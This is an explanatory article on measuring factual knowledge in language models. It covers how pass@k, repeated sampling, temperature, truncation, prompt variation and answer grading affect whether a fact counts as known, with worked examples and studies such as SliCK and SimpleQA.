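# Pass@k and repeated sampling as tests of whether a language model knows a fact

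## What it means to count a fact as known after k tries

Pass@k measures how likely a language model is to produce at least one correct answer in k attempts at the same task. It comes from research on models that write computer programs, and researchers have since used it to test whether a model knows a fact. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. It may therefore name two different cities as a painter's birthplace when asked the same question twice. A researcher testing whether the model knows the birthplace has to decide how many answers to collect and which of them count.

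The tests use closed-book questions, which the model has to answer without search, documents or other tools. A correct answer must then come either from information stored in the model's parameters during training or from a lucky guess, and most of the difficulty is in telling these apart.

### The hit rate

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer, right or wrong, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The model assigned a probability of 0.761 to "BMW" and 0.012 to "Volvo". It assigned a probability close to zero to "Volvo Buses", the gold answer (the reference answer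 against which a grader marks each attempt).

The hit rate p is the probability that one sample, meaning one answer drawn at random, is correct. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that a grader would accept. For the bus, p is about 0.012. The hit rate depends on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as the question, so p changes if the question is reworded or if the temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the draw) is changed.

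One sample misses with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.012, the formula gives 11% for 10 samples, 70% for 100 and near certainty for 1,000. "Volvo" did appear among the 1,000 answers that Gekhman and colleagues drew, though they note that this may be because the word is in the question. The formula cannot determine whether the model knows who builds the bus.

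### Four criteria for "knows"

The usual test checks a single answer, often from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. On this greedy criterion, the model knows the fact if that answer is correct. The test takes little compute, but *Inside-Out* argues that choosing token by token can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the correct answers more total probability. Suppose a model puts 0.3 on "NYC", 0.3 on "New York City" and 0.4 on "Albany", and each of these begins with a different token. Greedy decoding returns "Albany", although three in five samples would be correct on average.

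Under the any-of-k criterion, which applies pass@k to a single fact, a model knows the fact if at least one of k samples is correct. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) built a classification called SliCK on this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They gave the model each question under ten different prompts and collected one greedy and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They labeled a fact "Known" if any of the 170 answers was correct. They reason that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact.

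That reasoning works better for some questions than for others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, required one correct answer in 50 when they tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the codes that a medical vocabulary assigns to its 18,961 terms (HP:0001251 for ataxia, for instance). A model that knew every code but not which term it went with, and guessed at random, would find the right one within 50 draws about 0.3% of the time, so a correct answer is hard to attribute to luck. Luck is a much more plausible explanation for one of SliCK's examples, "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" The greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor", and the samples included "Musician" and "Journalist". "Journalist" is correct, so the fact counts as known, but a model that only listed common occupations would also have produced it.

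Under the majority criterion, more than half of the samples must be correct. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw eight samples per question at temperature 1 and require a majority to be correct on each of four questions about the same fact. Two of the four are reverse questions, which give the object of the fact and ask for its subject. Under this strict test, a model that names the band when asked who first played at a certain club, but not the club when asked where the band first played, does not count as knowing the fact.

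The threshold criterion does not depend on k and counts a fact as known if p is at least some stated value τ. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) formalised it for mathematics problems in *Beyond Pass@k* as Cover@τ, the fraction of problems with a hit rate of at least τ. They note that a majority rule amounts to τ = 0.5. The any-of-k rule has no fixed equivalent, because 1 − (1 − p)^k approaches 1 as k grows for every p above zero. With enough samples, the rule therefore counts as known any fact that the model has some chance of stating.

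Three hypothetical facts show how much the criteria can differ. The table gives the probability that at least one of k samples is correct.

| Hit rate p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 99.99% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | ~100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Under any-of-k with k = 10, the fact with p = 0.6 almost certainly passes, the one with p = 0.05 has about a 40% chance of passing, and the one with p = 0.001 almost certainly fails. At k = 1,000, even the fact with p = 0.001 is more likely to pass than not.

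More samples make a majority verdict more certain, whereas they make the any-of-k test easier to pass. For p = 0.6, the probability that more than half the samples are correct rises from 63% at k = 10 to 97% at k = 100, while for the other two facts it is negligible at either size. A threshold of τ = 0.01 would pass p = 0.6 and p = 0.05 and reject p = 0.001 at any k, because k then affects only how well one can estimate p. The greedy verdict depends on more than p. A fact with p = 0.05 may well pass if the model spreads the other 0.95 over hundreds of wrong dates, but it will normally fail if the model puts most of the 0.95 on one wrong answer, as it did with BMW.

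The disagreement is just as large on real questions. When Gekhman and colleagues applied SliCK to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, greedy decoding gave the correct answer under all ten prompts for 24% of the facts and under only some prompts for another 23%. The model gave the correct answer only in sampling for a further 17%, and never for the remaining 36%. So it knew either 24% or 64% of the facts, depending on the criterion. Researchers still use these categories, for example in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

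Philosophical definitions of knowledge can help somewhat with this choice. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) examines five standard definitions and what each would require of a language model. Two of the philosophers it discusses explicitly rule out lucky guesses, Crispin Sartwell because a guess is not a belief and Robert Nozick because a guess has no justification. Fierro and colleagues propose that a model believes a statement only if it assigns it high confidence relative to the alternatives. This counts against treating "Volvo" as a belief when its probability is 0.012 and that of "BMW" is 0.761. A birth date with a probability of 0.05 has a stronger case if every other date is much less likely.

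Being the model's most frequent answer may not be enough for a fact to count as known, though. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked several OpenAI models the same factual questions 100 times each at temperature 1 and checked the most frequent answer to each question. The more often that answer recurred, the more often it was correct, and for o1-preview, the best-calibrated model, its frequency roughly matched its accuracy. By that pattern, a most frequent answer that appears in only 5% of samples is usually wrong. This seems to count somewhat against criteria based only on rank, and in favour of those based on p.

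### Where pass@k came from

The measure comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode into C++ and allowed it up to B trials per task. In each trial, the system could compile one candidate program and run it on public tests. Their "success rate at B" was the fraction of tasks for which the system found an acceptable program within B trials. Searching over 100 candidates raised this rate from 25.6% to 44.7%.

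In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credit Kulal and colleagues with the measure and call it pass@k. They also give the now-standard method for estimating it from a limited number of samples. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample and 70.2% with 100. They report hit rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three of the problems.

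For code, counting any success among 100 makes practical sense because the tests exist before the programs do, so a programmer can run all 100 candidates and keep the one that works. Chen and colleagues make this assumption explicit by describing pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems with such an oracle, but only 44.5% when the sample with the highest average token probability under the model was chosen instead.

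Unit tests can pick out a working program from many samples, but facts have no such tests. Only someone who already knows that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District in Belize, or looks it up, can pick it out from samples that also contain "Belmopan". In *Inside-Out*, averaged over three models, 1,000 samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, but taking the most frequent answer was right for only 22.0%, barely better than greedy decoding at 21.2%. A single random sample was right 13.3% of the time. A correct answer among the samples is therefore at most a piece of evidence about what the model has stored, rather than a usable solution as it would be in programming.

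Pass@k can still be useful for finding which correct answers a model is able to produce at all. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses it with up to 100 samples to study this limit, which the paper calls the capability boundary of factual recall. Better training or better selection might later move those answers to the top, so it helps that pass@k is not very sensitive to how answers rank. This is a drawback when the question is what the model knows now. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces factual knowledge from training data to answers, includes pass@k among its measures but warns that it ignores how probability is spread over the responses.

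### Why the choice matters for hidden knowledge

Hidden knowledge is knowledge that can be read from a model's internal states but goes beyond what its outputs express. Anyone who claims to have found some must first say what counts as expressing a fact, because a more lenient test of the outputs leaves less to call hidden. In the *Inside-Out* experiment, the greedy criterion would leave the answers to 78.8% of the questions unexpressed, while any-of-1,000 would leave 55.7% for the same models. Each unexpressed answer is a candidate for hidden knowledge if it can be read correctly from the internal states.

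Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi use "latent knowledge" for facts that greedy decoding cannot reliably produce but sampling can. Any-of-k scoring counts those same facts as expressed, which makes the terminology confusing. Because it is lenient, it can also count a fact that the model produced only by chance.

Holding the outputs to a stricter standard than the internal states would be enough to create the appearance of hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this in *Inside-Out* by applying the same measure to both. For each question, they form every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and compute the share of pairs in which the correct one scores higher. They compute this share using scores based on the model's output probabilities, then using scores based on its internal states. They speak of hidden knowledge only if the share is higher for the internal scores than for every kind of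 output score by a statistically significant margin, as it was in all three models. Calderon and colleagues interpret such results more cautiously, suggesting that a fact that seems accessible only through a model's internals may be one that a different prompt would have brought out. Because p depends on the prompt, a low p under one wording is weak evidence of a low p under all of them.

### Two sets of questions

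EntityQuestions is one of two collections of questions that recur in these experiments. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues introduced it in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) to test search systems. They chose 24 relations from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and turned the triples into questions with templates such as "Where was [E] born?" and "Who is [E] married to?" Every triple comes with a supporting sentence in Wikipedia. Because of how search results are scored, they left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender. This also removed some of the easiest guesses. *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024) reports 176,560 training questions, 22,068 for development and 22,075 for testing.

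Because the wording is so uniform, differences in difficulty come mostly from the facts. But occupations and countries can still be guessed, so *Inside-Out* uses only four relations that are hard to guess and have a single clear answer: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. *Thinking to Recall* uses the same four, with 250 questions from each.

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions written by people. A typical one is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and a second person had to arrive at the same answer independently. To keep the questions hard, the writer saw four OpenAI models' answers to each one, and at least one of those answers had to be wrong. After a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated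 that about 3% had a fault in the question or its gold answer.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more problems with SimpleQA. For example, 119 questions asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. They removed near-duplicates and questions whose sources couldn't be reconciled, corrected gold answers, added acceptable ranges to many numerical answers, and balanced the topics. The resulting subset, called SimpleQA-Verified, has 1,000 questions. In September 2025, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% of them correctly without tools.

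Haas and colleagues also selected for difficulty. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and at the end they discarded questions that all of the leading models got right. This selection favours facts with low or middling hit rates, the facts on which the four criteria give different results. The gap between greedy accuracy and pass@100 on SimpleQA-Verified is therefore probably wider than it would be for facts picked at random, and neither number estimates how much a model knows in general.

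## Drawing the samples: greedy decoding, temperature and prompts

The hit rate p depends on the prompt and the sampling settings, so two research groups can measure very different values of p for the same fact in the same model without either making a mistake. This is most likely for facts with low or middling hit rates.

### Temperature

To choose a token, the model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler converts the scores to probabilities, and the temperature T enters at this step:

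p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Suppose that every plausible answer to a question is a single token. The model assigns probability 0.80 to one wrong answer and 0.05 to each of four others, one of which is correct. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, so it never gives the correct one. At T = 1 the hit rate is 0.05, and pass@16 is 56%. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared before rescaling, so the correct answer has 0.0025 out of a total of 0.65. The hit rate falls to 0.004, and pass@16 falls to 6%.

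For a second question, about a date, the correct answer again has a probability of 0.05, but the rest is spread over 95 wrong dates at 0.01 each. The correct answers to the two questions are equally likely to be sampled at T = 1, but not at any other temperature.

| Setting | One wrong answer at 0.80 | 95 wrong dates at 0.01 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | never correct | always correct | 50% |
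| T = 0.5 | p = 0.004, pass@16 = 6% | p = 0.21, pass@16 = 98% | 52% |
| T = 1 | p = 0.05, pass@16 = 56% | p = 0.05, pass@16 = 56% | 56% |
| T = 2 | p = 0.125, pass@16 = 88% | p = 0.023, pass@16 = 31% | 60% |

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found these two patterns and almost no others in four open models. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Either the success rate starts at 1 under greedy decoding and falls as T rises, or it starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. Their questions came from programming, mathematics and multiple-choice tests, but the endpoints should be the same for facts. A greedy answer is either right or wrong, and at a very high temperature the model produces noise. (In the first example p would level off at 0.2 instead of falling, but only because the example allows just five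 answers.)

The rise from 6% to 88% in the first column comes from taking probability away from the most likely answer, so it is no evidence that the model can distinguish the correct answer from the three equally likely wrong ones. At T = 2, the model gives each of these four answers in one sample out of eight. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, and here the four are tied at every setting.

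At a high temperature, a model also misses facts that it normally gets right. Gekhman and colleagues used this in *Inside-Out* to get a wrong answer to pair with each correct one. They took questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, drew 200 more answers at T = 2, and dropped any question that produced no wrong answer. An occasional miss at T = 2 is very weak evidence of ignorance, and I see no reason to treat an occasional hit as much better evidence of knowledge.

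### Greedy answers and sampled answers

Greedy decoding can miss a correct answer whose probability is split between several wordings, but it can also miss the single most probable answer. Suppose a model is asked to name an author, and it gives the first token "John" a probability of 0.6 and "Mary" 0.4. After "John", it divides the probability among many surnames, none of them above 0.3. After "Mary", it gives "Shelley" 0.95. "Mary Shelley" then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, while no answer beginning with "John" has more than 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Greedy decoding still returns an answer beginning with "John", because it picks the first name before it reaches the surnames. Finding the most probable answer for certain would mean comparing whole sequences, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

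Low temperatures have the same bias, because the sampler applies T to each token in turn and not to the answer as a whole. At T = 0.5, the probability of "Mary" as the first token falls from 0.4 to 0.31. The probability of "Mary Shelley" falls from 0.38 to 0.31, even though it was the most probable answer at T = 1. Sampling produces whole answers in proportion to the model's probabilities only at T = 1 with no tokens excluded.

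Random sampling can also make answers less accurate. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Loops to Oops* that if the correct first token has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, whereas a random draw misses it about half the time. They asked Pythia-12B, an older open model, to complete 95 lists of common knowledge, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, and averaged the results over five completions at each temperature. As the temperature rose, the lists contained fewer correct facts and more false ones. The eight-point gap in *Inside-Out* between greedy decoding and a single random sample is consistent with this result.

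### Is temperature 0 still available?

Papers often write "T = 0" for greedy decoding, although the temperature formula divides by T and is therefore undefined at zero. In theory the setting gives the same answer every time, and Orly and colleagues treat it as deterministic apart from external sources of randomness. One such source is a shared server that processes requests in batches. The size of the batch can change how the hardware rounds its sums, which may be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Sending the same request several times is an easy way to check whether the answers vary.

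Some commercial models no longer let users change the temperature. GPT-5 accepts only the default of 1, according to an error message a user quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A table compiled by users in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature only with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 does not accept one either. When the coding tool Cursor kept sending the parameter to that model through Amazon's Bedrock service, requests failed, as Cursor's staff acknowledged in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

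OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature settings for Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A researcher who asks for T = 0 there will get an ordinary random sample without an error message, and may report it as a greedy answer.

Some smaller commercial models let users vary the temperature. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes runs of gpt-5.4-nano and gemini-flash-lite at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. When the provider fixes the temperature, a researcher can measure p only at that setting. That is enough to compute pass@k, but it rules out the greedy criterion and makes comparison with an open-weight model at another temperature doubtful. Reasoning can also differ between the models, since according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot switch it off on that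 model.

### Truncation

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens (this k is unrelated to the k in pass@k). Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set value, such as 0.95. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's probability.

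Truncation can decide whether a model passes the any-of-k criterion. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.96 and the correct one 0.04. Without truncation, pass@100 is 98%. With top-p at 0.95, the wrong answer alone reaches the threshold, so the correct one is never sampled and the model fails at every k. Under truncation, then, a fact to which the model assigns some probability will not necessarily pass as k grows.

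The order in which temperature and top-p are applied can matter just as much. In the same example at T = 2, applying the temperature first raises the correct answer's probability to 0.17, and top-p then keeps it, whereas applying top-p first removes it. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the model Hermes-3 at T = 0.7 scored 12 points higher with top-p applied before the temperature than with plain temperature sampling. That was the largest of 72 such differences, and the other 71 stayed within 8 points.

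Truncation is useful for keeping out noise at high temperatures. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports results for a model late in reinforcement learning, on 150 problems with 320 samples each per setting. At T = 2 without truncation, a single sample succeeded 0.9% of the time and pass@64 was 29.5%. Setting min-p to 0.05 raised these figures to 23.8% and 46.7%. Truncation is therefore worth using to find solutions, but it is riskier when testing whether a poorly ranked fact is in the model at all, because it may remove the fact along with the noise.

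### Should the temperature rise with k?

In the Codex experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the number of samples. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, with top-p at 0.95 throughout. They reason that a higher temperature makes the samples more diverse, and pass@k counts a set of samples as a success if any one of them is correct.

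Sample diversity cannot fully explain why the best temperature can rise with k. Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that, for a single question, 1 − (1 − p)^k always increases with p, the probability that one sample is correct. The temperature that gives the highest p therefore gives the highest pass@k at every k, and diversity helps only if it makes correct answers more likely. If the samples are independent and the grading is perfect, the best temperature can change with k only for an average over questions that respond to temperature differently.

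The two invented facts in the table above behave this way. T = 2 is the best of the four settings for the first fact at any k, and greedy decoding is the best for the second. Averaged over the two, greedy decoding has the highest success rate with one attempt, at 50%, compared with 7% at T = 2. With 16 attempts, T = 2 has the highest, at 60%. The best temperature for the average has risen, although the best temperature for each question has stayed the same. With many samples, the easier question is very likely to be answered correctly at least once at a range of settings, so the average depends more on the harder one.

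Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must help questions with low success rates proportionally more than those with high ones, and average pass@k must have a single peak as the temperature varies. Neither condition is guaranteed. In one of Jeong's constructed examples, a fifth of the questions start out easy, and a higher temperature lowers their success rates while raising those of the others. The best temperature in this example falls from 1.0 at k = 1 towards 0.42 as k grows.

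Real measurements mostly show the rise. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation lowered pass@1 from 27.7% to 22.2% but raised pass@64 from 40.6% to 44.5%. Orly and colleagues found that the ideal mixture of temperatures beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but that tuning a single temperature to k recovered much of the gain. By their formula, the questions most sensitive to the choice of temperature at k = 100 are roughly those with p between 0.002 and 0.03. These are also the facts on which any-of-100 and stricter criteria disagree.

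Direct evidence on short factual answers mostly concerns a single attempt. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three models 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperatures. Accuracy fell in every case. The base version of Llama-3-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, dropped from 59.2% at T = 0.1 to 33.6% at T = 2 on the trivia questions. Some of that drop may come from the grading, since string matching missed many wordy correct answers and a high temperature could well make answers wordier.

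*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports almost no difference between T = 0 and T = 1. On 1,094 questions about rarely documented knowledge, the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in each of four newer and larger open models. Results for individual facts may still have changed, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. The contrast with the eight-point gap in *Inside-Out* suggests that how much sampling at T = 1 lowers accuracy varies a good deal between models and question sets.

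Neither experiment measured pass@k, so we don't yet know whether the Codex result carries over to facts. I expect the direction to carry over, because Jeong's argument does not depend on the task, but the specific temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 probably won't. A program has hundreds of tokens, and each draw can introduce an error. If every token has a 99% chance of avoiding one, a three-token answer is error-free 97% of the time and a 300-token program only 5%. Short answers should therefore tolerate higher temperatures.

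A programmer wants the temperature that finds the most working programs, but a researcher who tunes the temperature to get the highest pass@100 on facts is choosing the most lenient test, and the extra hits may be of the kind shown in the first column of the table. T = 1 without truncation seems the better default for measuring knowledge, because p is then the probability that the model itself assigns to a correct answer. A lower temperature is defensible as a stricter test, as long as nobody compares the results with figures from T = 1.

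### SliCK: ten prompts for every fact

In SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues varied the prompt as well as the draw. PaLM 2-S is a base model, which needs examples to show what form an answer should take, so they began each of the ten prompts for a relation with four randomly chosen questions and answers from that relation. The examples in one prompt about occupations include Nicolas Roeg, a film director, and Maurice Blondel, a philosopher, and the final question is what kind of work Ron Konopka does (the correct answer is geneticist).

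For the sampled answers, the model drew at T = 0.5 from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The whole dataset took more than 15 million answers, greedy ones included. The four categories have these names and definitions:

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | not considered | 23% |
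| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

The line between WeaklyKnown and Unknown depends heavily on the temperature. The earlier fact had a hit rate of 0.05 at T = 1 and one dominant wrong answer. If all ten prompts give the same probabilities, its chance of at least one hit in 160 samples at T = 0.5 is 46%, so it is slightly more likely to be Unknown than WeaklyKnown. At T = 1 it would almost certainly be WeaklyKnown. The 36% figure is for T = 0.5.

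To test whether the categories are meaningful, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small set of questions and answers). They used five training sets of 6,142 facts each. Four sets each contained facts from a single category, and the fifth had the natural mixture. They then tested each resulting model on facts that shared no subjects or objects with the training facts, so a correct answer had to come from what the model had learned before fine-tuning or from a guess. The table gives the accuracy in percent for each category of test fact, with training stopped at its best point.

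| Fine-tuned on | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.6 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 39.2 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 37.5 |
| Natural mixture | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 43.5 |

The categories keep the same order in every row. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave better overall results than training on HighlyKnown ones, mainly because the model did better on other MaybeKnown facts. After 50 passes through the data, the model trained on Unknown facts got 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test facts right, down from 95.6%. Gekhman and colleagues describe such losses as hallucination relative to what the model knew before.

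The WeaklyKnown column is the most relevant to the any-of-k criterion. These facts count as known only because a sample hit them, and after fine-tuning the model answered at best one in seven of them correctly. That is far more than for Unknown facts, so the hits are informative, but far less than we would expect if the model knew these facts. Some of the gap between WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts may also reflect guessing, if easily guessed relations have more WeaklyKnown facts.

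Even after the long training, no model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown facts right. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that at most about 3% of the Unknown labels are mistaken. I think the inference is weaker than it looks. If a model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each sample, it has a 20% chance of getting all 160 samples wrong, and it would normally get a single later answer wrong too. The low accuracy confirms that past misses predict future misses, but not that the model has stored nothing about the fact.

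Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), an earlier method that does not require the model to produce the answer. P(True) gives the model a question and a proposed answer, here the gold answer, and measures the probability it assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is true. Facts that score below some threshold count as unknown. When both methods labelled the same share of test facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of P(True)'s unknown facts than of SliCK's, so SliCK was better at identifying facts that the model failed to produce. Gekhman and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and the test favours SliCK because both depend on the model producing answers.

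Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested a method on Llama3-8B that takes less computation because it needs no samples. They counted a fact as known if the probability the model assigned to the gold answer exceeded a threshold tuned for the purpose. The resulting labels matched SliCK's split between known and unknown about 84% of the time on two sets of open-ended questions. However, the method scores only one wording of the answer, and Wang and colleagues found the scores unreliable unless they first let the model adapt to the style of the reference answers.

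### What a second prompt adds

Drawing more samples from one prompt improves the estimate of p for that prompt but gives no information about any other. Two facts can have the same average hit rate of 0.05 across ten prompts even if the model gives one fact with probability 0.05 under every prompt, and the other with probability 0.5 under one prompt and 0 under the other nine.

A researcher who picks one of the ten prompts at random and draws 160 samples from it will almost certainly find the first fact, but has only a 10% chance of finding the second, because only one of the ten prompts produces it. With 16 samples from each prompt, both facts are nearly certain to appear. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k can therefore mislead when p is an average over prompts but all the samples come from one. For the second fact and k = 16, it gives 56%, when the true figure is still 10%.

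This fits the SliCK result on fewer prompts. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten, the fine-tuned model answered more of the supposedly Unknown facts correctly, so the shorter test had mislabelled more of them. They conclude that several prompts are crucial. But removing each prompt apparently also removed its 17 answers, which would also make the test miss more known facts. A cleaner comparison would be between ten prompts with 16 samples each and one prompt with 160 samples.

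A hit under only one prompt in ten is harder to interpret. The examples in that prompt may have clarified the question, in which case results from the other nine prompts understate what the model knows. Or the examples may have biased a guess toward the correct answer. Four examples full of actors and film directors presumably make the model more likely to answer with a show-business occupation, whoever the question is about.

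The breakdown by relation gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. For "What type of music does [E] play?", 45% of the training facts were MaybeKnown and only 3% were HighlyKnown, compared with 24% and 61% for "What is the capital of [E]?" The model's greedy answer on music often depended on which four musicians came first in the prompt, as we would expect if it were choosing among a few common genres. The answers could also have varied because many musicians play several genres, while the gold answer names only one.

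SliCK's ten prompts also don't cover all the ways of asking. They vary the examples but not the question's wording, so a fact that the model gives only when the question is worded differently stays Unknown. Calderon and colleagues cover more ways of asking, with four different questions about each fact.

### What to report

A hit rate or a pass@k figure is hard to interpret, and impossible to reproduce, without these settings:

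- The exact model version, whether it is a base model, whether reasoning was on, and which service or software ran it.
- The full prompt, including any examples, with the number of different prompts and of samples per prompt. If there were several prompts, the hit rate for each is more useful than the average alone.
- The temperature, and whether the service accepted it or ignored it. "Greedy" should mean that the software took the top token at each step, and the report should say whether repeated runs agreed.
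- Every truncation setting, including defaults, and whether truncation came before or after the temperature. Defaults are easy to overlook: in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, gemini-flash-lite had a default top-p of 0.95 and kept its default top-k even in runs that set top-p to 1. For the open-weight models, the researchers had to switch off the sampling settings that came with the release.
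- The limit on answer length, because a model that reasons first can use up its tokens before it answers, and a grader may then record a miss.

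## Grading the answers, and why grading errors grow with k

Under the any-of-k criterion, a single grading mistake among hundreds of samples can decide whether a fact counts as known.

### Exact match, word overlap or a language model

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the gold answer, apart from capitals and punctuation. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects every other wording of the right one. In *Inside-Out*, exact match recognised only 19% to 40% of the distinct correct answers, depending on the relation. The effect on pass@k is milder, because one match per question is enough. The gold answer appeared among the 1,000 samples for about 36% of the questions, while a language-model grader accepted at least one answer for 44%. For the Volvo B58, exact match would have marked all 1,000 answers wrong, since the model never wrote "Volvo Buses".

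Word overlap gives partial credit for shared words. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the gold answer and the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the answer. "Volvo" scores 0.67 against "Volvo Buses" (the shares are 1 and 0.5). But "August 27, 1910" also scores 0.67 against "August 26, 1910", so no cut-off can accept the first answer and reject the second.

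Most recent studies therefore use a language model as the grader, giving it the question, the gold answer and the proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B, which is larger than the models they were testing and comes from a different family. Simple prompts did not work well enough, so the researchers wrote a short decision tree for each relation. For spouses, the grader first checks that the gold answer is a person, then that the proposed answer is a person, and then whether the two are the same person. If they seem to differ, it checks once more before marking the answer incorrect. If that check fails, the grader returns an error, and the whole question was dropped from the study.

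### Borderline answers

Even a perfect grader needs a rule for what counts as correct. The Volvo B58's hit rate of 0.012 comes almost entirely from the answer "Volvo", which Gekhman and colleagues counted as correct. Volvo Cars is a separate company from the bus maker, so a stricter rule could reasonably reject "Volvo", and the hit rate would fall to almost zero.

Calderon and colleagues graded answers to WikiProfile, their benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, as correct, incorrect, partially correct (right, but at a different level of detail) or other (refusals and answers the grader cannot assess). For example, "Kasur" is correct when the gold answer is "Kasur District", but "The Black Panther Party" is only partially correct when the gold answer is Fred Hampton, one of its leaders.

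They compute a question's score from the correct and incorrect answers alone. With three correct answers, one incorrect, two partial and two other, the score is 3/4, although only three of the eight samples were correct. One correct answer and seven refusals would score 1. The two excluded labels, partial and other, made up less than 5% of responses, and handling them differently barely changed the results. For a model that often refuses, how they are handled could matter a great deal.

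An answer that lists several candidates is several guesses. If the grader accepts any answer that contains the gold answer, ten samples that each name ten occupations amount to 100 guesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for factual recall, uses a stricter grading prompt. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, both "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" and "Malia" alone are graded as incorrect.

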